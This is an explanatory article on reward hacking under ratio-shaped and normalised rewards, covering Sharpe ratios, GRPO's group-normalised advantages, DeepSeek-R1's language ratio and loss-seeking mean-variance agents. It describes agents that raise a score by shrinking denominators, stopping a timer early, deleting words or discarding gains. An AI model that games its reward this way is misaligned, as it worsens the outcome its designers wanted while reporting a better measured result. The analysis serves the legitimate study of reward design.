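# Reward hacking under ratio-shaped and normalised reward functions in reinforcement learning

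## What the reward measures and where the division enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward stands in for something the designer wants, and reward hacking means raising the measured reward while worsening the outcome the designer cares about. This can happen in a particular way when the designer divides the reward by something else, such as its standard deviation, a run time or the length of an answer. The agent can then raise the fraction by shrinking the denominator, which may be easier than increasing the numerator.

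Suppose an agent can follow one of two policies, or ways of behaving. The high-earning policy collects a reward of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the steady policy collects 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two rewards are independent and normally distributed, the high-earning policy collects more about 96% of the time. But its mean divided by its standard deviation is only 2, compared with 10 for the steady policy. An agent that maximises this ratio will therefore choose the steady policy, even though it earns a tenth as much on average. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. The agent can arrive at this choice in different ways, depending on where in the system the division takes place.

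### Policies, returns and advantages

More exactly, a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation, or state, the agent may meet. After each action the environment returns a reward, a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less, and the value of a policy $\pi$ is the return it can expect:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

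Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight.

The reward in this formula is nearly always a proxy for the true objective, which the agent never observes. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) give the example of a driving task that uses mean velocity as a proxy for good traffic flow. Maximising mean velocity could lead vehicles to block highway on-ramps.

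Many current systems learn by a policy gradient. The policy produces some rollouts (sampled episodes or answers), and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions with good results more probable. If every rollout earns between 99 and 101, an algorithm that uses the raw reward pushes strongly to make all of them more probable, and noise hides the small differences that matter. The algorithm therefore first subtracts a baseline, which estimates what the policy would have earned anyway, to get the advantage. With a baseline of 100, a rollout that earned 101 has an advantage of +1 and becomes more probable, while one that earned 99 has an advantage of −1 and becomes less probable. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, but dividing by a number that varies from one task to the next may change it.

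Two formulas that divide by a standard deviation recur throughout the subject. One is the Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe proposed in 1966 for judging investments. Ma, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, define it for a policy as

$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\eta - \tilde{\eta}}{\sqrt{\zeta}}$$

where $\eta$ is the policy's mean reward, $\zeta$ is the variance of the reward, and $\tilde{\eta}$ is the risk-free reward, the most that any policy can earn with no variance at all. If no policy is free of variance, they set $\tilde{\eta}$ to zero. They also exclude zero-variance policies from the comparison, because the quotient has no value there.

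The opening example assumed a risk-free reward of zero, and the ranking of the two policies depends on that assumption. With a risk-free reward of 0.9, the steady policy earns an excess of only 0.1 and its Sharpe ratio drops to 1, below the high-earning policy's 1.82. The high-earning policy ranks first once the risk-free reward exceeds about 0.82.

The other formula is the z-score, which is an observation minus its batch's mean, divided by the batch's standard deviation. A reward of 7 in a batch with mean 5 and standard deviation 2 has a z-score of 1. Although the z-score is easy to confuse with the Sharpe ratio, the Sharpe ratio measures a whole policy, and a policy can raise it by making its rewards less variable. A policy can't raise its average z-score against its own batch this way or any other, because the z-scores in a batch always average to zero.

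### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered the first formal definition of the problem. Write $J_1$ for a policy's value under the true objective and $J_2$ for its value under the proxy. The two are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

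In words, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. Ties do not count.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values all three rooms equally. If the robot's reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2 respectively. This reversal makes the proxy hackable. A reward that covers the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen, but it is unhackable because it never ranks one choice of rooms above another that the owner prefers.

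The opening pair of policies fits the definition if the true objective is average reward and the proxy is average reward divided by its standard deviation. Switching from the high-earning policy to the steady one raises the proxy from 2 to 10 and lowers the true objective from 10 to 1.

The condition about the true objective matters because an investor who can borrow without limit at the risk-free rate has good reason to care about the ratio itself. If the rewards are returns in excess of that rate, the investor can hold the steady policy at fifty times its original size and earn 50 with a standard deviation of 5. That is the same spread as the high-earning policy, with five times the mean. Most agents cannot scale up a policy this way. For example, a controller that steadies a factory by running it at a tenth of its output cannot recover the lost output by borrowing.

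Strictly speaking, ratios fall outside the theory that surrounds the definition. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only finite environments and Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. Under such a reward, a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. The Sharpe ratio, a mean divided by a standard deviation, is not such a sum, which is why *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) describes it as non-cumulative. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks in which risk matters.

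The two inequalities are still well defined for a ratio, since they need only two rankings of the same policies, but the theorems do not necessarily hold. In the best known theorem, which covers the set of all policies, two rewards that each rank some policies above others can be unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order. On finite sets of policies, non-equivalent unhackable pairs exist under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected.

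A hackable proxy does not guarantee that hacking will happen. The definition requires only that a bad switch exist somewhere in the set of policies, and training may never come near it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test based on the policy that training produces. The test starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. It counts as reward hacking any case in which optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy did. Under this test, the steady policy, which earns a true reward of 1, counts as hacking if the base policy earned 10, but not if the base policy earned 0.5, because the true reward has then increased.

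### Why designers divide

One good reason to accept a denominator is that it allows comparison across scales. A grader may spread its marks widely on one prompt and bunch them together on another, so a gap of two points means different things on each. Dividing by the spread puts both sets of marks on a common scale. It also removes units, as Ma and colleagues note of the Sharpe ratio. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for catalytic materials, justifies normalised rewards on the grounds that absolute rewards can have unstable scales and compare poorly across prompts.

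Aversion to risk is another reason to use a ratio as the reward. Most portfolio managers try to maximise risk-adjusted return rather than return alone, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026). The Sharpe ratio is defined only over a period of time, but the paper's trading agent needs a reward at every step. It therefore learns from the differential Sharpe ratio, which approximates how much the latest return changes a running Sharpe ratio.

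A designer could also penalise risk by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, but someone must then choose the multiple. Ma and colleagues point out that this choice can be subjective, and that a ratio is more straightforward because it gives the reward the policy earns per unit of risk. However, the standard deviation is a blunt measure of risk. According to CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, it penalises upside and downside deviations equally, so a Sharpe ratio can lack monotonicity, the property that an outcome at least as good in every case never scores lower.

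Division also keeps policy-gradient steps in a similar range when the scale of the rewards changes. The size of a step grows with the size of the advantages, so if rewards become ten times larger, the steps do too, and a learning rate that worked before may now wreck the policy. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, reports that normalising rewards among answers to the same prompt keeps the learning signal reliable even when rewards are sparse.

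### Three places for a normaliser

For these reasons, designers put the normaliser (the quantity they divide by) in different parts of the system, and where they put it affects how the agent can hack the reward.

When the division is in the objective, the designer asks for the highest ratio, and the agent can raise its reward directly by shrinking the denominator. For a ratio of mean to standard deviation, cutting the standard deviation by one per cent raises the ratio by about as much as increasing the mean by one per cent. Suppose a trading agent follows the high-earning policy and then buys hedges that reduce its mean return from 10 to 6 and its standard deviation from 5 to 2.5. Its ratio rises from 2 to 2.4. The agent gave up 40 per cent of its earnings because the objective rewarded the exchange, not because it exploited a bug or a measurement error.

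The reward can divide by a quantity measured from the environment. In a constructed example, an agent rewrites programs, and its reward is the old run time divided by the new one. If a program used to take 10 seconds and now takes 5, the agent earns a reward of 2. If the agent makes the timer stop early, so that it reads 0.1 seconds, the reward rises to 100 even though the program is no faster. The denominator is a timer reading, which the agent can lower by writing better code, skipping part of the work, or interfering with the clock. Skalse and colleagues class such interference with the process that generates the reward as a special case of reward hacking.

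A reward can also divide by a word count instead of by time. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a reasoning model that tended to mix languages in its written working. To discourage this, the company added a reward equal to the number of words in the target language divided by the total number of words. The model writes all the words, so it influences both counts. A text of 100 words with 90 in the target language scores 0.9. Deleting the other ten words raises the score to 1, but so does deleting everything except a single word in the target language.

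DeepSeek-AI combined this term with other rewards, including one for correct answers on reasoning tasks. A model that stopped reasoning would presumably lose much of that reward, so a ratio that the policy can influence is less dangerous as one term among several than as the whole reward. The language term slightly reduced the model's performance, which DeepSeek-AI accepted to get readable text.

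**In the update rule.** The main example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. For each question, the policy produces a group of $G$ answers, 64 in their experiments, and each answer receives a reward. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

GRPO's advantage for an answer is the z-score of the answer's reward within its group, with the group's mean as the baseline. PPO, which GRPO builds on, gets its baseline from a second network that is typically about as large as the policy, so dropping that network saves considerable memory and computation. When the reward arrives only at the end, every token (a word or a piece of one) in an answer receives the same advantage. *DeepSeek-R1* uses the same formula, with 16 answers per question.

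Suppose one of a group's four answers is right and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The advantages would be the same if the reward for a right answer were 100. If all four answers get the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero, so *CatalyticMLLM* adds a small positive constant to the variance before taking the square root.

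In Shao and colleagues' procedure, the algorithm computes the advantages before updating the policy and treats them as constants during the update. The policy's own answers determine the spread of the rewards, but the update contains no term that credits the policy for narrowing it. Dividing by the spread changes how strongly each group of answers moves the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that advantages are larger on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The same rescaling applies when the rewards barely differ, so scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as one right answer and three wrong ones, whether the extra hundredth reflects a better answer or a quirk of the grader.

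## Why a ratio can score a worse outcome higher

An agent that maximises the ratio of mean reward to standard deviation will give up some of its mean to reduce its spread, and a little calculus gives the rate of exchange. Let $\mu$ be the policy's mean reward after subtracting any risk-free reward, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation, and let $S = \mu/\sigma$. The gradient, written $\nabla$, points in the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises a quantity fastest. By the quotient rule,

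$$\nabla S = \frac{\nabla \mu}{\sigma} - \frac{\mu \, \nabla \sigma}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\big(\nabla \mu - S\,\nabla \sigma\big)$$

Inside the brackets, $S$ is the amount of mean that offsets one unit of spread. An agent with a score of $S$ gains by giving up anything less than $S$ units of mean to remove one unit of spread, so the higher its score, the more mean it will sacrifice for the same reduction. An agent following the high-earning policy, which scores 2, will sacrifice up to 2 units of mean, while one following the steady policy, which scores 10, will sacrifice up to 10.

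The rule also holds for large changes. A new policy with mean $\mu'$ and standard deviation $\sigma'$ scores higher exactly when $\mu - \mu' < S(\sigma - \sigma')$. The trading agent that hedged gave up 4 units of mean to reduce its standard deviation by 2.5 units. With $S = 2$, any loss of mean below 5 units would have raised its score.

A variance penalty subtracts a multiple $\beta$ of the variance from the mean. The gradient of $\mu - \beta\sigma^2$ is $\nabla\mu - 2\beta\sigma\,\nabla\sigma$, so a small reduction in the standard deviation counts for $2\beta\sigma$ times as much as an equal increase in the mean. This weight falls towards zero as the policy becomes steadier, whereas under the ratio it rises if the mean holds up.

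Ma and colleagues prove that, if the denominator is always positive, a policy has the highest ratio if and only if it maximises the numerator minus $\kappa^*$ times the denominator, where $\kappa^*$ is the highest ratio any policy can reach. Maximising a ratio therefore amounts to penalising spread with a fixed weight, but the available policies determine that weight and the designer does not. Ma and colleagues find the weight with a method that Werner Dinkelbach published in 1967. The method starts with any weight, finds the best policy at that weight, takes that policy's ratio as the next weight, and repeats until the weight stops changing. The table applies it to three policies from the earlier examples, and the last four columns give the mean minus the weight times the standard deviation.

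| Policy | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 2.4 | Price 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning | 10 | 5 | 2 | **10** | 0 | −2 | −40 |
| Hedged | 6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 6 | **1** | 0 | −19 |
| Steady | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | **0.76** | **0** |

With no penalty on spread, the high-earning policy scores highest, and its ratio of 2 becomes the next penalty per unit of spread. The hedged policy scores highest at that penalty, and the steady policy scores highest at 2.4 and again at 10, where the process stops. Without the steady policy, the process would have stopped at 2.4. A single small, very regular source of reward has quadrupled the penalty on spread for every other choice the agent might make.

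### When more reward lowers the score

Rewarding steadiness can be sensible, but the standard deviation also counts unusually good results as spread. Suppose a policy earns 1 with probability 0.9 and 11 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 3, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation is about 0.67. If the 11 drops to 2 and nothing else changes, the mean falls to 1.1 and the standard deviation falls to 0.3. The ratio rises to about 3.67, even though the only change was to make one outcome much worse.

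The ratio therefore lacks monotonicity. If the better result exceeds the ordinary one by $d$, the ratio is

$$S = \frac{1 + 0.1d}{0.3d} = \frac{1}{0.3d} + \frac{1}{3}$$

which falls whenever $d$ grows. A one-in-ten chance of a million scores barely more than a third, and a one-in-ten chance of 1.01 scores about 334.

Not every improvement lowers the ratio. Take a reward $x$ that arrives with probability $p$, and raise it by a small amount $\delta$. The mean rises by $p\delta$ and the standard deviation changes by $p\delta(x-\mu)/\sigma$. Putting both into the gradient shows that, for a policy with a positive mean, the ratio falls when

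$$x > \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

For the policy that earns 1 or 11, the threshold is 6.5, so raising the 1 would increase the score, while raising the 11 would lower it.

Černý (2020), in *The Hansen ratio in mean–variance portfolio theory*, gives an economic explanation for the threshold. The explanation uses an investor whose satisfaction from wealth $x$ is $x - x^2/2$, which rises until $x$ reaches 1, the bliss point, and then falls. If such investors can choose how much of each investment to hold, they rank investments with positive means exactly as the Sharpe ratio does. When they hold the best amount, they reach the bliss point at the threshold above. A designer who uses the ratio therefore adopts the preferences of an investor who becomes less satisfied as returns rise past that threshold.

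Černý's example has three outcomes: a loss of 1% with probability one sixth, a gain of 1% with probability one half, and a gain of 2% with probability one third. The mean and the standard deviation are both 1%, so the ratio is 1. Raising the best outcome from 2% to 11% raises the mean to 4% and the standard deviation to 5%, so the ratio drops to 0.8.

An investor who held the improved version could recover the old score by giving away everything above 2%. The monotone Sharpe ratio builds on this observation. Zhitlukhin (2018), in *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance*, defines it as the best ordinary ratio the holder of a payoff $X$ could reach by discarding some non-negative amount $C$, which may differ from one outcome to the next:

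$$S_{\text{mon}}(X) = \sup_{C \ge 0} S(X - C)$$

*Semimartingale theory of monotone mean–variance portfolio allocation* (2019) shows that, for payoffs with a positive mean and some chance of loss, this equals an "arbitrage-adjusted Sharpe ratio" that Černý had introduced in 2003. In the same case, Zhitlukhin reduces the search over every possible way of discarding to a search for one number, $c$:

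$$\frac{1}{1 + S_{\text{mon}}^2} = \min_{c}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(1 - cX)_+^2\big]$$

The subscript plus sets negative values to zero, so any outcome larger than $1/c$ adds no penalty. For Černý's improved payoff, measured in per cent, the best $c$ is one half. The right-hand side is then 0.5 and the monotone ratio is 1, the same as before the improvement.

The difference between a payoff's monotone ratio and its ordinary ratio is the most an agent could raise its score by discarding reward. If the two ratios are equal, no way of discarding reward can raise the score. In Zhitlukhin's example, the return is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 1. Capping it at 1 cuts the mean by about 40% but raises the ordinary ratio from 1 to about 1.03.

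Setting aside part of a payoff can reverse a ranking by Sharpe ratio. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) compares two payoffs, each with three equally likely outcomes. The first pays −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2, and the second pays −0.3, 0.6 or 2.4. The first has the slightly higher Sharpe ratio, 0.811 against 0.802, although the second never pays less. If 0.9 of the second's best outcome is set aside, leaving 1.5, its ratio rises to 0.816, which the first cannot match.

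The monotone ratio is much less informative when every reward is positive, as is often the case outside finance. The agent could then discard all reward above some small constant, which would leave no spread, so the monotone ratio is infinite. This is true of both the policy that earns 1 or 11 and the policy that earns 1 or 2. The infinite value correctly indicates that discarding reward can raise the ordinary ratio without limit, but it does not distinguish the better policy from the worse one.

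### Scale, tiny spreads and losses

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies the mean and the standard deviation equally, so their ratio does not change. According to *What is the Sharpe ratio, and how can everyone get it wrong?* (Rivin, 2018), the Sharpe ratio was originally meant to use this property in finance to separate superior strategies from mediocre ones that a manager had enlarged with borrowed money.

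The same property gives an agent that chooses how much to do no incentive to do more. In a constructed example, a trader chooses a position of size $c$. Its own orders move the price against it, so its mean profit is $10c - c^2$ and its standard deviation is $5c$. Mean profit peaks at 25, when $c$ is 5, and the ratio there is 1. But the ratio equals $2 - 0.2c$, so it is highest when the position is as close to zero as the trader can make it. At a position of 0.1, mean profit is 0.99 and the ratio is 1.98. The monotone ratio is also unaffected by scale, so using it would not remove the incentive to trade less.

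The ratio also grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero while the mean stays positive. A mean of 0.01 scores 10 if the standard deviation is 0.001, and 1,000 if it is 0.00001. The factor $1/\sigma$ outside the brackets of the gradient grows too, so the learning steps become larger as the agent approaches a standard deviation of zero, where the ratio is undefined.

A floor is a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. It makes the division possible when there is no spread, but a guaranteed reward of 0.001 divided by a floor of $10^{-8}$ still scores 100,000. Ma and colleagues assign each zero-variance policy a large artificial variance so that the optimisation never selects it, but this does not exclude policies with almost no variance.

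When the mean is negative, a larger standard deviation raises the ratio. A policy that loses 1 on average scores −1 if its standard deviation is 1, and −0.1 if its standard deviation is 10. The second policy could lose 2 on average and still score higher, at −0.2. When $S$ is negative, the gradient term that normally penalises spread rewards it.

The reversal does not affect which policy is best overall if at least one policy has a positive mean, because the policy with the highest ratio then has a positive mean too. It does affect an agent whose mean is still negative, because the quickest way for that agent to improve its score may be to gamble. Ma and colleagues need an assumption to exclude a related error. Their method uses the square of the ratio, which would rank a ratio of −3 above a ratio of 2, so they assume that the best ratio exceeds the absolute value of any negative one. The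 monotone ratio is zero for every policy whose mean is zero or less, which removes the incentive to gamble but also gives a losing agent no credit for losing less.

### The lucky agent that seeks a loss

So far the agent has changed its spread by choosing among whole policies. An agent that acts in stages can also adjust its later actions to offset its earlier luck. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, studied objectives that combine the mean and variance of the total reward over a fixed number of steps. They noted that a decision maker who has unexpectedly good luck early on may deliberately seek losses later, because a large total would add to the variance.

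A ratio can score a worse outcome higher even in a task with only two stages. Suppose the first stage gives a reward of 1 or 5 with equal probability. In the second stage, the agent can either work, for a reward of 1, or burn, for a reward of −2.

| Plan | Total if the first stage pays 1 | Total if the first stage pays 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always work | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
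| Burn only after a 5 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Burn only after a 1 | −1 | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.71 |
| Always burn | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The best plan under the ratio is to burn 2 after winning 5. The agent ends with 3 instead of 6, but the score rises from 2 to 5. A variance penalty with a coefficient above 0.4 leads to the same plan, so the behaviour comes from including the variance of the total in the objective, not from division.

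The example breaks Bellman's principle of optimality, on which much of reinforcement learning relies. Under that principle, the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached, so an algorithm can work backwards from the last decision to the first. But an agent that has just won 5 and plans afresh would choose a certain gain of 1 over a certain loss of 2. The original plan requires the loss because the total would have been 2 had the first stage gone badly, and the loss keeps the agent's actual total closer to that figure.

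To follow such a plan, the agent needs to know what it has already earned. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this with an even smaller problem, in which the total reward must have zero variance. The agent may stop at once with nothing, or accept a first reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and then choose a second reward of 0 or 1. A policy that sees only the current state must stop at once. A policy that also sees the running total can always earn exactly 1. It chooses 1 after a first reward of 0, and 0 after a first reward of 1, again turning down a free reward after a good start.

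If the objective measures the spread of individual rewards over the long run, instead of the spread of the total, the agent gains nothing by lowering an unusually high total. Ma and colleagues show that a fixed rule that picks one action for each state can maximise this version of the Sharpe ratio. Bellman's equation still fails because the penalty at each step depends on how far the reward is from the policy's average reward, and that average depends on what the agent does later (Xia, 2020, *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance*).

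Mannor and Tsitsiklis also show that finding the best policy can be very hard. Deciding whether any policy achieves at least a given mean with at most a given variance is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems for which nobody knows one. In their proof, the agent has an even chance of ending at once with nothing. Otherwise it passes through a series of states and chooses to gain or lose a specified whole number in each. Its total has zero variance only if the gains and losses cancel exactly, so finding a zero-variance policy means splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, a well-known NP-hard problem. If the policy cannot see the running total, the question remains hard even when all the numbers are small.

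These results concern the worst case. When rewards are whole numbers of moderate size, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give workable methods for several versions of the problem and approximations for others. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, guess the mean of the total reward, so that the squared distance from the guess can be treated as an ordinary penalty. They add the running total to the state, solve the resulting problem by working backwards from the final step, update the guess and repeat. The method always converges, but sometimes only to a local optimum. In their experiments, it found the global optimum for the portfolio and queueing problems but only a local one for inventory management.

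A designer can't rely on the problem being hard in general to prevent bad plans. An agent could find the plan that burns 2 after winning 5 by trying all four possibilities.

A milder form of the same behaviour appears when an agent can adjust its position continuously. Zhitlukhin considers a single risky asset whose price moves without jumps, and finds that the highest Sharpe ratio comes from holding an amount proportional to the gap between a target gain and the gain so far. The agent therefore invests less as it nears the target and more after losses. It never overshoots the target, so it never has anything to discard, and its ordinary and monotone Sharpe ratios are equal. If prices can jump, the agent may land above the target. Černý and colleagues show that under monotone preferences it then stops investing but keeps what it has gained, so even a measure that never rewards destroying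 money can limit how much the agent tries to earn.

### Risk aversion and waste

A defender of the ratio could argue that much of this behaviour is ordinary caution. People buy insurance even though it costs more on average than it pays out, and a designer who divides by the standard deviation has asked for caution. Low variance can be part of the goal outside finance too. Xia lists equal waiting times for customers in a queue, consistent product quality and steady wind power for an electricity grid. Reward hacking requires the true objective to get worse, so an agent that gives up average reward for steadiness its owner values is not reward hacking.

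A pension fund might need to collect at least 0.5 every year to pay its members. The steady policy falls short less than once in a million years if its returns are normally distributed. The high-earning policy falls short in about 3% of years. A fund with no reserves could reasonably choose the steady policy and accept a tenth of the income.

If the fund can save surpluses for later years, it has almost no reason to prefer the steady policy. Over ten independent years, the high-earning policy collects 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, while the steady one collects about 10. The fund's goal is to pay pensions, and whether a low yearly spread helps it do that depends on its reserves, which the ratio does not include.

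The fund should also be careful about which quantity it tries to keep steady. *Losing money with a high Sharpe ratio* (Vovk, 2011) uses a simple example to show that an investor can lose everything and still have a very high ratio. Suppose a fund gains 10% in each of 99 months and loses all its money in the next. Its average monthly return is 8.9%, its standard deviation is about 10.9%, and its monthly ratio is 0.81. The average depends on the sum of the returns, but the fund's final wealth depends on the product of its monthly growth factors, and a single return of −100% makes that product zero. Vovk finds that an investor can lose money with a high ratio only if all or nearly all of it disappears in a single period.

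An agent that holds cash is harder to judge. If every available investment loses money after costs, cash is the right choice. Suppose instead that the market earns 6% a year above the risk-free rate with a standard deviation of 18%, a ratio of one third. An agent that invests 1% of its money in the market and holds the rest in cash earns an excess of 0.06% with a standard deviation of 0.18%, also a ratio of one third. A very cautious owner might approve, because this agent does better than a fully invested one in years when the market falls. An owner who wanted growth would not approve, but the agent gets the same score whichever owner it has.

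If the designer forgot to subtract the interest on cash, the agent can raise its ratio much further by holding only cash. The numerator then counts risk-free interest as if the agent had earned it by taking risk, and the denominator is close to zero. An agent that moves into cash for this reason is exploiting an accounting error, regardless of its owner's attitude to risk.

Risk aversion can justify giving up a good outcome to improve a bad one, as the hedging agent did if its hedges paid out when its other investments fell. An agent that discards gains improves nothing in return, so risk aversion cannot justify its choice. Compare the policy that earns 1 or 11 with the one that earns 1 or 2. The bad outcome is the same in both, so anyone who prefers more to less would choose the first. Even someone who wanted the second could choose the first and give away 9 whenever they earned 11. The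 second policy is dominated, meaning that it is never better and sometimes worse.

Switching from 1 or 11 to 1 or 2 raises the ratio but lowers every true objective in which more reward is strictly better, because 1 or 11 dominates 1 or 2. The switch therefore meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking however cautious the owner is. The same is true of the agent that burns 2 after winning 5, since always working gives the same total after a bad start and a higher one after a good start.

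Zhitlukhin's monotone ratio never ranks one payoff below another if every risk-averse investor would like the first at least as much. This standard also covers some cases in which neither payoff is better in every outcome. For example, adding pure noise to a payoff can make some outcomes better, but no risk-averse investor would want it.

The argument about dominated choices assumes that more reward is never worse for the owner. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a manufacturing process that deposits material on components. The engineer wants to deposit as much as possible but also to keep the components similar. A component with 11 units of material may be useless in a batch where the others have 1. If so, a machine that stops at 2 has done what the engineer wanted. The amount deposited is then only part of the true objective, because each component's value also depends on how closely it matches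 the rest.

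## What agents trained on risk-adjusted rewards have done

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* uses the differential Sharpe ratio, which Moody, Wu, Liao and Saffell proposed in 1998, as its daily reward. Like the Sharpe ratio, the differential version is not monotonic, so a trading agent can receive a smaller reward for a larger profit.

### A daily reward with a peak

The calculation uses two running averages: $A$, the average return, and $B$, the average squared return. Each day's return $R_t$ moves both of them by a small step $\eta$:

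$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \eta\,(R_t - A_{t-1}), \qquad B_t = B_{t-1} + \eta\,(R_t^2 - B_{t-1})$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* sets $\eta$ to about 1/252, because a year has about 252 trading days. The variance of the returns is $B - A^2$, so with a risk-free rate of zero the running Sharpe ratio is $A/\sqrt{B - A^2}$. The differential Sharpe ratio, $D_t$, is the rate at which this ratio starts to change as $\eta$ increases from zero. An increase in $A$ raises the ratio at a rate of $B/(B-A^2)^{3/2}$, and an increase in $B$ lowers it at a rate of $\tfrac{1}{2}A/(B-A^2)^{3/2}$. Multiplying each rate by the day's change and adding the results gives

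$$D_t = \frac{B_{t-1}(R_t - A_{t-1}) - \tfrac{1}{2}A_{t-1}(R_t^2 - B_{t-1})}{(B_{t-1} - A_{t-1}^2)^{3/2}}$$

Without the time subscripts, the numerator multiplies out to $BR - \tfrac{1}{2}AR^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}AB$. If the average return $A$ is positive, the reward rises until the day's return $R$ reaches $B/A$, where the numerator's slope, $B - AR$, is zero, and then falls. Since $B = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$, the peak is at $\mu + \sigma^2/\mu$, which is also the threshold above which a larger outcome lowers the ordinary Sharpe ratio.

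If an agent has averaged a gain of 0.1% a day with a standard deviation of 0.1%, then $A$ is 0.001, $B$ is 0.000002, and the reward peaks at a gain of 0.2%.

| Day's return | −0.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.34% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −31 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | about 0 | −31 |

The reward is negative for gains above about 0.34%, and a gain of 1% earns the same reward as a loss of 0.6%. Suppose the agent can buy an asset that will either gain 1% tomorrow or stay level, with equal probability. The asset cannot lose money, but an agent that considers only tomorrow's reward does best by investing a fifth of its money and keeping the rest in cash. If the asset rises, the portfolio gains 0.2%, which earns the highest possible reward, whereas investing everything would earn a reward of −31.

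The exact running ratio peaks at the same return but falls much less steeply beyond it. If the agent gained 10% in a day, its running ratio would drop from 1 to about 0.22. The differential Sharpe ratio greatly exaggerates this drop because it extrapolates linearly from the initial rate of change. It gives a reward of about −4,800, which corresponds to a drop of 19 in the running ratio.

If the agent has been losing money, $A$ is negative and the parabola opens upwards. With an average loss of 0.1% a day and the same standard deviation, a loss of 0.2% gives a reward of −1, a loss of 1% gives 31 and a gain of 1% gives 71. A losing agent therefore has a strong incentive to take large risks, since large losses and large gains are both rewarded.

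These examples use an unusually steady record. A daily Sharpe ratio of 1 is equivalent to nearly 16 a year if the days are independent, because the mean grows with the number of days and the standard deviation only with its square root. The peak is at $A(1 + 1/S^2)$, where $S$ is the running daily ratio, so it moves to much larger gains when the record is more ordinary. In tests on market data, the agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* earned about 12.1% a year with an annual standard deviation of 12.5%. Those figures put the peak at a one-day gain of about 13%, which a diversified stock portfolio almost never makes. The penalty on large gains therefore mostly affects agents whose profits are very steady.

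### The investor that stayed in the safe asset

In *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012), an agent trained to maximise a Sharpe ratio avoided risky investments almost entirely. In the simulation, the agent could hold a safe asset, such as short-term treasury bills, which paid a fixed rate of interest and which it could sell at any time. It could also put a fixed fraction of its cash into a riskier asset, which it could not sell for a set number of steps. The riskier asset's interest rate switched at random between a high and a low value, and the asset might not pay out at all.

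The reward was the logarithm of the investment's return, which adds up from step to step. Tamar and colleagues trained one policy to maximise the mean total reward, a second to maximise the mean while keeping the variance of the total below 20, and a third to maximise the mean divided by the standard deviation. Their algorithm kept running estimates of the mean and variance and updated them faster than the policy, because a single episode cannot give an unbiased estimate of how the variance changes with the policy.

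Tamar and colleagues found, as they had expected, that the policy that maximised average reward took more risk and earned more than the policy with limited variance. The Sharpe policy almost never invested in the risky asset. They plotted the three distributions but gave no means or standard deviations in the text, so it is hard to say how much this caution reduced earnings. They called the Sharpe policy's behaviour very risk-averse, said that it deserved more research, and suggested that other risk measures might be more prudent.

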